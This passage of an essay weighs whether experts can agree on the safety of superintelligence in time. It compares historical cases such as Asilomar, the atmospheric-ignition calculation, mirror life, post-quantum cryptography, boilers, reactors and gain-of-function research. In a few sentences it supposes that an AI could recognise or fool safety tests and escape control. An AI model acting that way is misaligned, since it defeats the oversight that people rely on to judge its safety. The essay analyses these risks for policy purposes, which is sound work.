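Conservative norms also explain only part of the delay. Continuous measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii began only in 1958, and before then many scientists thought the oceans would absorb most of the extra gas. Looser norms would not have produced those measurements sooner, and they would not lead to tests of a superintelligence either.

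Cotra does not want to abandon the norms, because she guesses that loosening the link between science and policy would be much more likely to produce vaccine bans than well-designed AI rules. When the newsletter AI Snake Oil argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, she was more sympathetic than most people who share her level of concern, although she strongly disagrees with the newsletter about the risk itself. Yet she thinks the norms have "a serious chance of getting us killed" with AI, because the field changes much faster than anyone can study it.

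Cotra concludes that researchers "have a shot" at a consensus in time. She concedes that the evidence on AI risk will almost certainly never be as strong as the evidence on tobacco or greenhouse gases. But she argues that superintelligence is not arriving without warning. People used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet or let them run unsupervised, and everyone now knows that people do all three. She adds that scientists also come to agree by arguing about how to frame a problem and by noticing whose predictions turn out right.

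Track records are a promising source of evidence because they build up before a superintelligence exists, though they too come only from weaker systems.

At least two readers replied to the essay. Gustaf linked to older posts on the forum LessWrong as background, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Science Doesn't Trust Your Rationality* (2008), which argues that science demands overwhelming experimental evidence because its rules assume that individuals reason badly. Will Kiely quoted the essay's hopeful conclusion and asked how large "a shot" it meant, and what probability Cotra gave to human extinction before 2040. His first question is a good one because "a shot" could mean 5% or 50%, and the essay gives no number.

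### When fast agreement is wrong agreement

Slowness can also protect a community from settling on the wrong answer, though Cotra treats it as a drawback. The philosopher Kevin Zollman illustrated this in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) with four medical researchers. They know the success rate of an old treatment, but not whether a new one is better or worse. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only the last two test the new one.

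The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, each with a likelihood ratio of two-thirds. The chance of two such misleading results is 16%. If everyone hears both results, the four researchers' probabilities that the new treatment is better fall to about 18%, 30%, 32% and 46%. Nobody now favours it, so nobody tests it again and the group never discovers its mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about the other test, her probability would have been about 56% and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

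Zollman then simulated groups of different sizes, 10,000 times each, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. In some groups, each researcher saw only the results of their two neighbours in a ring, while in others everyone saw all the results. The rings found the better treatment more often, but the fully connected groups were much faster.

Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six people. Among those of six, the best predictor of success was the share of possible links that existed, and networks with fewer links did better. How unequally people were connected had no correlation with success, which suggests that the errors did not come from everyone watching a few prominent researchers.

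The result holds only when the problem is hard. In Zollman's simulations, the old treatment works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) reran the model with other values. For six researchers, the ring's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and effectively vanished at 53%. With 100 researchers and the original 0.1-point difference, the ring always found the right answer and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group.

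Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that sharing less is poor advice for real communities, because they can rarely know in advance how hard their problem is. The researchers recommend that communities collect more data, or deliberately test the options instead of only using the current favourite.

*Temporal Network Epistemology* (2022) used data on real social contacts and got similar results. Wrong consensus occurred only in isolated cases, all in the fully connected network and on the more difficult problems. However, the network based on real contacts was less likely to reach the correct consensus than most of the artificial ones, and too little contact can stop people from agreeing at all.

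Determining whether a plan for superintelligence is safe looks like a hard problem in the relevant sense, because decisive tests are scarce and a safe plan may differ only subtly from a nearly safe one. AI researchers also read each other's results within days, so the field is closer to the fully connected group than to the ring. Judging by the model, they could drop a good safety method after a few unlucky results and then never collect the evidence that would show it works.

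In Zollman's model, researchers who make the opposite mistake and wrongly adopt the new treatment keep seeing its poor results and eventually give it up. With superintelligence, the first poor result could be a catastrophe, so the model understates the danger of agreeing too quickly that an approach is safe.

Communities do better if their members disagree for a while, and according to Rosenstock and colleagues, this finding does hold when the model is changed. A tight deadline makes such disagreement harder to sustain. But *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* points out that whatever keeps a field diverse can also do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works. Stubborn researchers who also share little with each other may never agree. For AI safety, a sensible compromise would be to fund rival teams to work on different methods for a fixed period and have them all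 publish everything.

### Institutions that state the result

The IPCC, which the United Nations set up in 1988, is the usual model for the fourth step. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how it works. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau picks authors for their expertise and for a balance of regions, institutions and disciplines. The authors divide into three working groups and try to reach agreement by argument, without voting. Where they cannot, they report their uncertainty in standard terms, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Governments then edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

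Governments approve the IPCC's text before they negotiate, which makes the science harder for them to dispute then, but the approval procedure produces no new evidence. The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive, so the IPCC would be a poor guide to who should give the final permission to build something.

The procedure is also slow. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), each cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. A cycle that began now would end in 2032 or 2033, and Kokotajlo and Altman have said superintelligence could exist before then. The UN's new scientific panel on AI will instead report every year, which leaves less time for review.

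Critics also complain, according to Bommasani, that authors who must agree tend to focus on numerical estimates of expected outcomes, and so omit or play down extreme possibilities. This is a serious drawback for AI, because experts disagree most about extreme risks, and the case for banning superintelligence rests on those risks.

Bommasani, a researcher at Stanford, nonetheless wants to adapt the IPCC's approach. He argues that AI policy has many sources of evidence and some good summaries of it, especially the International AI Safety Report, but no established process for forming a consensus. He proposes that NeurIPS provide one. It is the largest AI research conference, and more than 16,000 people attended in person in 2024. He suggests three cheap pilots: a year-round working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve disagreements, and public debates with surveys of researchers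 before and after the conference.

He would start with two topics: which tests of AI models are reliable enough for laws to depend on, and how to decide which models a law should cover. Governments have often decided the second by the amount of computing power used in training. Both questions are about practices, not about whether a particular plan is safe.

Bommasani expects some researchers to object that policy is outside NeurIPS's scope. He answers that the conference already accepts papers on AI policy and that its scope has always grown. He also admits that the AI industry is entangled with NeurIPS through the conference's funding, leadership and attendees, but thinks conflict-of-interest rules can manage this. That seems optimistic, because the conference already uses such rules for reviewing individual papers, where a conflicted reviewer can step aside, but a large share of its experts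 would have a conflict if it were to judge whether the industry's main product is safe.

The other objection is that AI researchers disagree too much to reach a consensus. Bommasani replies that climate scientists also disagreed fiercely at first, and that people who disagree about a risk can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty about it. The second reply also applies to the sceptic who distrusts the tests. If experts agreed before a test what each result would mean, and what would show that an AI had fooled the test, they would at least multiply their odds by the same likelihood ratios afterwards.

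## Technologies whose safety rules were agreed in advance

Scientists have occasionally agreed on how to handle a danger before anyone had seen it do harm. The evidence behind these agreements has varied widely. Genetic engineers in the 1970s had almost none, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project had a theory they trusted. Biologists now warn about "mirror" organisms that nobody can make yet. Cryptographers have spent a decade attacking each other's designs.

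### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work: giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The signers argued that both might be dangerous, but had no evidence that either was. As far as anyone knows, researchers kept to the pause.

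In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed that every experiment should include containment as strict as its estimated risk warranted. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) describes physical containment, which ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories, and biological containment, which meant using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, stayed off limits. The participants accepted the principle almost unanimously, although James Watson and Joshua Lederberg, both Nobel laureates, opposed the restrictions.

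People who disagreed about the size of the risk could accept this scheme because its rules would loosen if the fears proved unfounded and tighten if they did not. Optimists could therefore accept strict rules at first, and pessimists could let work resume.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on the conference in June 1976. As the main funder of American biology, NIH could enforce them by withholding grants, and companies mostly followed them voluntarily. An NIH team then tested the original fear in a high-security laboratory by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. NIH relaxed the rules in stages from 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little more than standard laboratory practice.

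The Asilomar agreement held, in that the rules changed with the evidence and the feared epidemic never came. But the danger turned out to be small, so Asilomar is little evidence of whether such an agreement would last if researchers discovered that the work was dangerous and had to stop.

Critics objected mainly to who took part and what they discussed. Nearly everyone at Asilomar wanted the research to go ahead. The organisers limited the agenda to laboratory accidents, setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the pause. Despite the experts' agreement, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium in 1976 when Harvard planned a laboratory for the riskier experiments. *Asilomar Conference*, an encyclopedia entry, calls the meeting a watershed in regulation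 but describes its broader implications as controversial.

Miller's diversity condition implies that an agreement among people who all want to proceed deserves less trust. The narrow agenda and shared outlook also made this agreement much easier to reach. Berg later pointed out that most of the scientists involved worked in public institutions and had few commercial interests to defend. AI companies would find this lack of commercial interests the hardest part of the precedent to reproduce. *The Asilomar Conference* (2015) is a 67-page investigation by Katja Grace of whether the success story is true and what it implies for AI. It was released by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI.

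### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, and that the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Only a few leaders of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had to be convinced that this would not happen. They could not test it with an explosion, because a bad result would have killed everyone. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, one of those leaders, as saying it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run that risk.

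Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division, said in a 1991 interview that Teller gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, whose work "put the question really at rest". The interview appears in Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

A fusion reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains more energy from fusion than it loses. Hot air loses energy fast because its electrons radiate it away. Konopinski, Teller and a colleague calculated the rates of gain and loss over a range of temperatures. Where they lacked measurements, they deliberately chose the most dangerous assumption, for example that fast-moving nitrogen nuclei would react every time they touched.

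Even then, the losses always exceeded the gains, though the margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor of about 1.6 at its narrowest. To reach that point, a bomb would have had to heat more than 1,000 cubic metres of air to a temperature that no bomb then under consideration could produce. At that scale, another process, which Compton discovered in the 1920s, would drain still more energy.

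The physicists made agreement much easier by exaggerating the danger. Their calculation used about the highest reaction rate that physics allowed, so a sceptic who distrusted the estimated rate had little to object to. They could disagree about the true value of anything uncertain, as long as they agreed that it could not be worse than the value they had used and that they had left out no important process.

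The record is less conclusive than Bethe's summary. The surviving report dates from August 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, so it is hard to know how complete the calculations were before the test. The report gives no probability of disaster. It concludes that it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but calls for further work because the argument was complex and had a weak experimental basis. James Conant, a senior administrator who watched the test, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire because the flash lasted so much longer than he expected.

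The conclusion has since held for hydrogen bombs thousands of times as powerful. But in 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with two and a half times the predicted force, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing. Their prediction was a best estimate, whereas the atmosphere calculation used worst-case assumptions and still left a margin, which is a much better basis for an irreversible decision.

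### Mirror life

Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed components and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. Evolution cannot produce one from existing life, but a laboratory might eventually assemble a mirror bacterium. Chemists can already make some large mirror proteins.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argued that immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so mirror bacteria could probably infect people, animals and plants with little resistance. Many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them either. The scientists acknowledged that their analysis was uncertain, but they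 could not rule out lethal infections across a large share of plant and animal species.

They also explain why the Asilomar solution would not work. Researchers could make a mirror bacterium depend on nutrients found only in a laboratory, but once it existed, someone else could remove that safeguard fairly easily. Drugs and resistant crops could protect only a fraction of what would be at risk. The signers therefore recommend that nobody create mirror organisms, that funders not pay for attempts, and that governments consider controls on key steps, such as making a complete mirror genome. They propose no new restrictions on making individual mirror molecules, which have medical uses.

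This agreement is more persuasive than most statements with 38 signers because most of the signers began as sceptics, and some had hoped to build mirror bacteria themselves. They also came from many fields, including immunology, ecology and synthetic biology. Still, the signers chose themselves, so they may not represent the views of experts in general.

Scientists would lose little by waiting to create mirror life. Adamala and colleagues estimate that the ability to do so is at least a decade away, and they see few benefits that other methods could not provide. Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, in which two of the signers look back on the warning, gives a range of 10 to 30 years.

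Other scientists were invited to challenge the warning's analysis, and follow-up meetings took place in 2025, starting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. *Planetary Protection & Biosafety* lists Manchester and Singapore as further hosts. Much of the later debate has been about how far research should go short of making a whole organism, for instance whether anyone should build a mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to make proteins. As of 2026 the agreement remains a recommendation, with no binding international ban. It has held so far, but nobody is yet able to break it. It will be harder to maintain if mirror bacteria become cheap to make or turn out to be profitable.

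### Encryption for computers that do not exist yet

A large quantum computer could break the encryption that protects most internet traffic. Nobody has built one big enough, but mathematicians have known since 1994 how it would do so. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited the world's cryptographers to propose replacements and attack each other's proposals. It received 82 proposals, and 69 met its requirements.

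Cryptographers cannot prove that a candidate cryptographic system is secure. They come to trust it when capable people have tried hard to break it and failed. NIST therefore decided in advance that a candidate would fail if breaking it took less work than finding the key of a standard cipher, AES-128, by brute force, which takes roughly 2¹⁴³ elementary operations on an ordinary computer. Experts who disagreed about a design's merits could then agree on what would disqualify it.

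The competition exposed many bad designs, some of them very late. A system called SIKE, based on a method from 2011, reached the fourth round on 5 July 2022. On 30 July a contributor to NIST's mailing list reported an attack that broke its smallest version in about 62 minutes on a single processor core (Doge Protocol (2022), in *Key recovery attack on SIDH*). Castryck and Decru, in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*, later cut the time to about ten minutes and broke the strongest version in just over three hours. Their attack relied on a theorem published in 1997, which specialists had not connected to SIKE's method in eleven years of studying it.

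Many other designs failed besides SIKE. *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (Bernstein, 2023) counts the original designs whose smallest versions researchers had shown by November 2023 to fall below NIST's threshold.

| Group of designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All original submissions | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Still unbroken after the first round | 48 | 12 (25%), all after that round |
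| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%), all after the first round |

A random choice of 28 from the 48 unbroken designs would have included seven later failures on average, so NIST's experts did worse than chance. Bernstein suggests that they may have favoured speed over security. He designed some of the competing systems and is a persistent critic of NIST, but the tallies are easy to check. Bad luck may explain part of the gap, because the failures were not independent. Four of the ten failed designs used the same kind of mathematics and failed together, and two more were closely related. The more important result is that at least a quarter of the designs that survived a full round of public attacks by specialists were still insecure.

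NIST responded to this uncertainty with more rounds and a mixture of designs. It chose four systems in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024, after what NIST (2024) called an eight-year effort. Two, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, rely on lattices, which are regular grids in hundreds of dimensions that are hard to navigate without a secret key. The third, SLH-DSA, uses different mathematics.

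AI has since begun to test this agreement. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had helped researchers find a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a later signature standard. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review. According to Qtonic Quantum's newsletter *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards*, HAWK's designers saw the attack in June and withdrew the scheme 17 hours after the public announcement.

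The November 2026 results concerned ML-KEM and ML-DSA, standards already in wide use. Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that solves some of the lattice problems behind them much faster than earlier methods when the lattices are extremely large. It had shown the work to outside cryptographers on 16 November, and two weeks later their panel published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026).

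The panel concluded that the attack is far from breaking either ML-KEM or ML-DSA. The attack gains its advantage as *n*, one dimension of the lattice, grows, but both standards keep *n* at 256 and become stronger by adding more components of that size. At 256, the attack is far slower than existing ones and would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. The panel still expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move to the new standards, designing systems so that operators can replace a broken component quickly, and standardising more varied designs.

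In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) expected experts to need weeks or months to work out what the results meant for the standards. Two days later, NIST (2026) announced that it remained confident in the standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster. NIST could respond quickly largely because experts share a measure of success, which is how much computation an attack requires.

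Experts agreed less about what to do next. The US National Security Agency also called for a faster switch to post-quantum cryptography, after AI companies disclosed separate discoveries that affect some older encryption. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the urgency because the new algorithms are relatively young. Anthropic still ranks two of them, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, among the strongest systems available, but Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that the company's findings lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice they use.

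### The conditions that favour early agreement

The experts in these cases agreed on different things. At Asilomar they agreed on practices, and in the mirror-life warning they agreed that mirror life should not be built. Cryptographers agreed on the best available designs but expected some to fail. Only the Manhattan Project physicists agreed in advance that a specific, irreversible step would be safe, which is the kind of agreement the *Statement on Superintelligence* requires.

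| Condition | Recombinant DNA | Atmospheric ignition | Mirror life | Quantum-resistant encryption | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted theory of the danger | Weak | Strong | Moderate | Strong for known attacks | Weak |
| Safe small-scale tests | Yes | Not of ignition itself | Of molecules only | Yes | Of weaker systems only |
| Few decision-makers | Yes | Yes | Few able laboratories | One lead agency | A few rival companies and states |
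| Low cost of waiting | Moderate | No | Yes | No | Disputed |
| Recovery from a mistake | Uncertain at the time | Impossible | Probably impossible | Partial | Possibly impossible |

Whenever experts concluded that work could go ahead, they had a strong theory or informative tests to rely on, though at Asilomar the best tests came after the first rules. For mirror life, the experts had neither a complete theory nor a safe way to test the organism. They could agree to hold back because they would lose so little by waiting, which mattered more here than in the other cases.

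AI has no theory comparable to the energy calculation. Nobody can work out from a training method what goals a much more capable system will have, or put a firm upper limit on the harm it could do. Assuming the worst, as the Manhattan Project did, therefore gives the opposite answer for superintelligence, that a disaster is possible. Biologists reasoned similarly about mirror life and recommended not building it.

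AI researchers can run small-scale tests, but the results are hard to extrapolate. Cryptographers can attack a smaller version of a cipher and calculate how the difficulty grows with its size. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate how an AI's behaviour will change as it becomes more capable, and an AI may also recognise that it is being tested.

AI partly meets the condition of having few decision-makers, because only a handful of companies can afford to train the most capable models. But these companies compete with each other across national borders, and no single body has the power over them that NIH had over the biologists it funded.

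Supporters of a ban argue that the world would lose little by waiting, because narrower AI tools could deliver most of the benefits of superintelligence, much as mirror molecules can be useful without mirror bacteria. Companies and governments that fear falling behind a rival expect to lose much more. If experts accepted the supporters' argument, they might agree to wait without settling whether superintelligence can be safe.

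At least a quarter of the cryptographic designs that survived a round of expert attack later failed. Cryptographers could tolerate this high failure rate because they expected failures and could replace a broken design, although eavesdroppers might still read old messages they had stored. Developers may not get a second attempt if a superintelligence escapes control, so a similar failure rate among approved plans for superintelligence would be disastrous.

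## Technologies where agreement came late or failed

Steam boilers killed people for a century before American engineers agreed on how to build them. Nuclear engineers calculated the risk of a meltdown in great detail, but they were still arguing about the calculations when a meltdown happened. Biologists have disagreed since 2011 about whether anyone should make dangerous viruses more transmissible. Geneticists set conditions in advance for starting a pregnancy with an edited human embryo, but one scientist went ahead without meeting them.

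### Steam boilers

Eighteenth-century boilers rarely worked above 10 pounds per square inch and seldom exploded. In the early 1800s engineers began to use pressures above 30 pounds. In *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*, Bartrip reports two explosions and three deaths in Britain in the first decade of the century, 104 explosions and 209 deaths in the 1840s, and 483 explosions and 710 deaths in the 1860s. Better record-keeping explains part of the rise, but from about 1840 deaths also grew faster than the total power of the country's stationary engines.

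The first deadly steamboat explosion in the United States happened near Marietta, Ohio, in 1816. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, a committee in Philadelphia proposed the next year that every steamboat boiler should pass a test and have two safety valves, one of them locked so the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the idea in 1817, and Congress required much the same in 1852.

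Ignorance caused part of the delay. Many people believed that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen and that the hydrogen then exploded, or that only a sudden rise in pressure could burst a boiler. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, used federal money to test both theories, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry, and disproved them. The institute's reports of 1836 and 1837 recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties. But few people on the rivers read them, and confusion about the causes continued into the late 1840s.

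Congress passed a weak steamboat safety law in 1838. It gave inspectors no criteria, and their only income was a $5 fee from the owner of each boat they inspected. A law passed in 1852 created a federal inspection service, required engineers to be licensed, and required an annual test of each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure.

Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, found no effect from the 1838 law on the western rivers but a large one from the 1852 law. In 1853 there were 0.0022 explosions per million person-miles, compared with an expected 0.0095 without the 1852 law. However, the rate had already fallen from about 0.08 in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852, as builders and crews slowly improved their equipment and methods. A technology can therefore become much safer before anyone agrees on a standard for it.

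In Britain, boiler inspection spread through private bodies. The engineer William Fairbairn founded an inspection association in Manchester in 1855, partly to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". He invited 635 steam users to join, and 271 did. Insurance companies soon offered inspections too. In 1870 and 1871, witnesses before a parliamentary committee agreed that bad construction and misuse caused most explosions, but they proposed five different remedies. The committee rejected compulsory inspection. Bartrip doubts that the committee was objective, since many members came from manufacturing or trade and its chairman helped run the Manchester association.

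American factories had no national standard either. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, a history from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts more than 2,000 boiler explosions in the society's first decade, the 1880s. In March 1905, an old backup boiler exploded in a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and shot up through three floors and the roof. The collapse and fire killed 58 people. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* credits the disaster with prompting Massachusetts to appoint a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908.

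ASME formed a national committee in 1911. Some manufacturers opposed limits on pressure, and one Philadelphia engineer accused the society of trying to sabotage his company. The first code, dated 1914 and published in 1915, was 114 pages long. According to ASME, 49 US states and every Canadian province have since written parts of the code into law.

The agreed standard came 99 years after the explosion of 1816 and ten years after Brockton. The fairest estimate of the delay between known danger and agreed standard is probably about 80 years, counting from the Franklin Institute's first report, because by then engineers had good evidence about both the danger and its causes. Boiler engineers also had thousands of accidents to learn from, each of which destroyed at most a ship or a few buildings. Nuclear engineers could not accept that many accidents, because a single one could do far more damage.

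### Nuclear reactors

In the 1960s American power companies ordered reactors much larger than any they had run. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, issued 38 construction permits between 1963 and 1969 for reactors bigger than the 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek, New Jersey. Operating experience was limited to reactors of about 200 megawatts or less. According to a history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which later took over the AEC's regulatory work, this "design by extrapolation" worried even some strong supporters of nuclear power.

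Experts had trusted the containment building around a small nuclear reactor to hold a melted core, but in 1966 they realised that a large core might melt through it. Public safety then depended on the emergency cooling system, which floods the core if the normal cooling water escapes. Nobody had tested one at full scale. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested the idea on an electrically heated model core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. Steam pressure blocked the emergency water, and about 90% of it ran out through the break that had let out the original coolant.

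The AEC's regulators took the result seriously, but argued that it did not show that existing designs were faulty. The model did differ from a real reactor in many ways. The AEC also tried to keep the tests quiet, and in June 1971 it hurriedly issued interim rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, called the rules "operationally vague and meaningless", and scientists at the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts.

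The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) held public hearings to settle the matter. They began in January 1972, took 135 days over a year and a half, and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Ford and Kendall (1974) list the participants as the AEC's regulatory staff, the four reactor manufacturers, a group of 18 utilities and an alliance of 60 citizens' groups. The hearing board consisted of AEC employees. The hearings exposed disagreements among the AEC's own experts without resolving them, and the final rule made small but important changes. In 1974 Congress split the AEC and gave regulation to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

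The AEC had meanwhile tried to calculate the risk of an accident. A 1957 government study estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people, but it relied on expert opinion for how likely that was. Later estimates of the probability differed enormously. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts a dispute over the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed. General Electric, which made reactors, put it below one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff put it at one in 1,000.

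The *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, was meant to do better. Nearly 60 experts worked on it, using fault trees, which are diagrams that show how failures of single parts combine into an accident. Suppose either of two pumps can cool a reactor, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000. But if there is also a one in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables both, the total is about one in 900. An analyst who overlooks the fire will get an answer eleven times too low, even if the arithmetic is right. In March 1975, while the study was being finished, a technician at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to cables while using a candle to look for air leaks, and the fire nearly disabled a reactor's safety equipment.

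The study estimated one core meltdown in about 17,000 years of reactor operation, while many regulators had assumed one in a million years. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single events that disabled several systems. But the study's summary presented nuclear power as much safer than familiar dangers such as fires and air crashes.

Critics disagreed even about whether the study overstated or understated the risk. In November 1974 the Union of Concerned Scientists and the Sierra Club argued that the draft seriously underestimated the hazards (Gruss, 1974, *Union of Concerned Scientists Criticizes AEC Safety Report*). A later analysis, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, concluded that the study's figures were most likely too pessimistic. The Lewis committee, an outside panel that the NRC set up in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis, praised the method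 but could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. According to the NRC, the committee also thought the study had greatly understated its margin of error. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its full endorsement of the study's summary.

Two months later, on 28 March, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling started as designed, but the operators, confused by their instruments, cut it to a trickle, and about half the core melted. The containment held, and very little radioactivity escaped. Regulators had concentrated on breaks in large pipes, but this accident began with a small leak and human error, which the *Reactor Safety Study* had identified as major risks.

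The NRC then tightened the training and licensing of operators, placed at least two inspectors at every site, and required evacuation plans for a ten-mile radius. It also set up an office to study malfunctions, because similar malfunctions had occurred at other plants and nobody had shared what they learned. Investigators called for more risk assessment, and by 1982, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspections. Engineers had come to agree on how to use the method, but they agreed much less on the exact risk of a meltdown.

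Experts could not settle that risk by calculation alone because nobody could show that the list of possible failures was complete, and checking the answer against experience would take too long. Alvin Weinberg, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, calculated in *Science and Its Limits* that 1,500 reactor-years without a meltdown would give only about 50% confidence that the rate was below one in 2,000 reactor-years. By the same reasoning, 95% confidence that it was below one in 17,000 would take about 51,000 reactor-years, or roughly 500 years with a hundred reactors. The physicists who ruled out igniting the atmosphere avoided this problem because they needed only an upper limit on one process they understood well.

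### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 the public learned that two laboratories, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, had made H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of such experiments, often called gain-of-function research, say the work shows which natural mutations to watch for and helps with vaccines. Opponents fear that an accident could start a pandemic.

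In July 2014, soon after safety failures at US government laboratories, two groups of scientists, both including prominent microbiologists, issued rival statements. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail work that creates potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible assessment of its risks and benefits. Scientists for Science answered that laboratories could do such research safely and that it was essential for fighting disease.

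Their estimates of the risk differed by a factor of more than three million. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby used the record of accidental infections in American high-security laboratories to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic for each year that one laboratory worked on such viruses. Fouchier allowed for the extra precautions in his own laboratory and estimated less than one pandemic in 33 billion years. The two sides had the same accident records but disagreed about whether those records applied to Fouchier's laboratory, so more records of the same kind would have done little to resolve the disagreement.

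In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new work of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS while it studied the question. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after adopting a procedure for reviewing individual projects. The two camps still disagreed, despite a commissioned assessment of more than 1,000 pages.

The dispute became much more political after COVID-19, whose origin remains contested. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding until a "safer, more enforceable, and transparent policy" was ready, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025). The order allowed 120 days to write the policy, but the White House missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for the government, said there was no practical reason for the delay (Reason, 2025).

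The White House approved the new policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) summarises this as work that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, such as helping it to spread or evade vaccines. Earlier rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) explains that the new ones depend on what the research could lead to. This closes an obvious gap but requires more judgment about experiments that nobody has done yet.

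Experts still disagree about gain-of-function research. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. In the fifteen years since the ferret experiments, the US government has stopped the research twice and restarted it once, each time without a scientific consensus. Governments could stop and restart AI research in the same way if AI researchers stay divided.

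### Heritable genome editing

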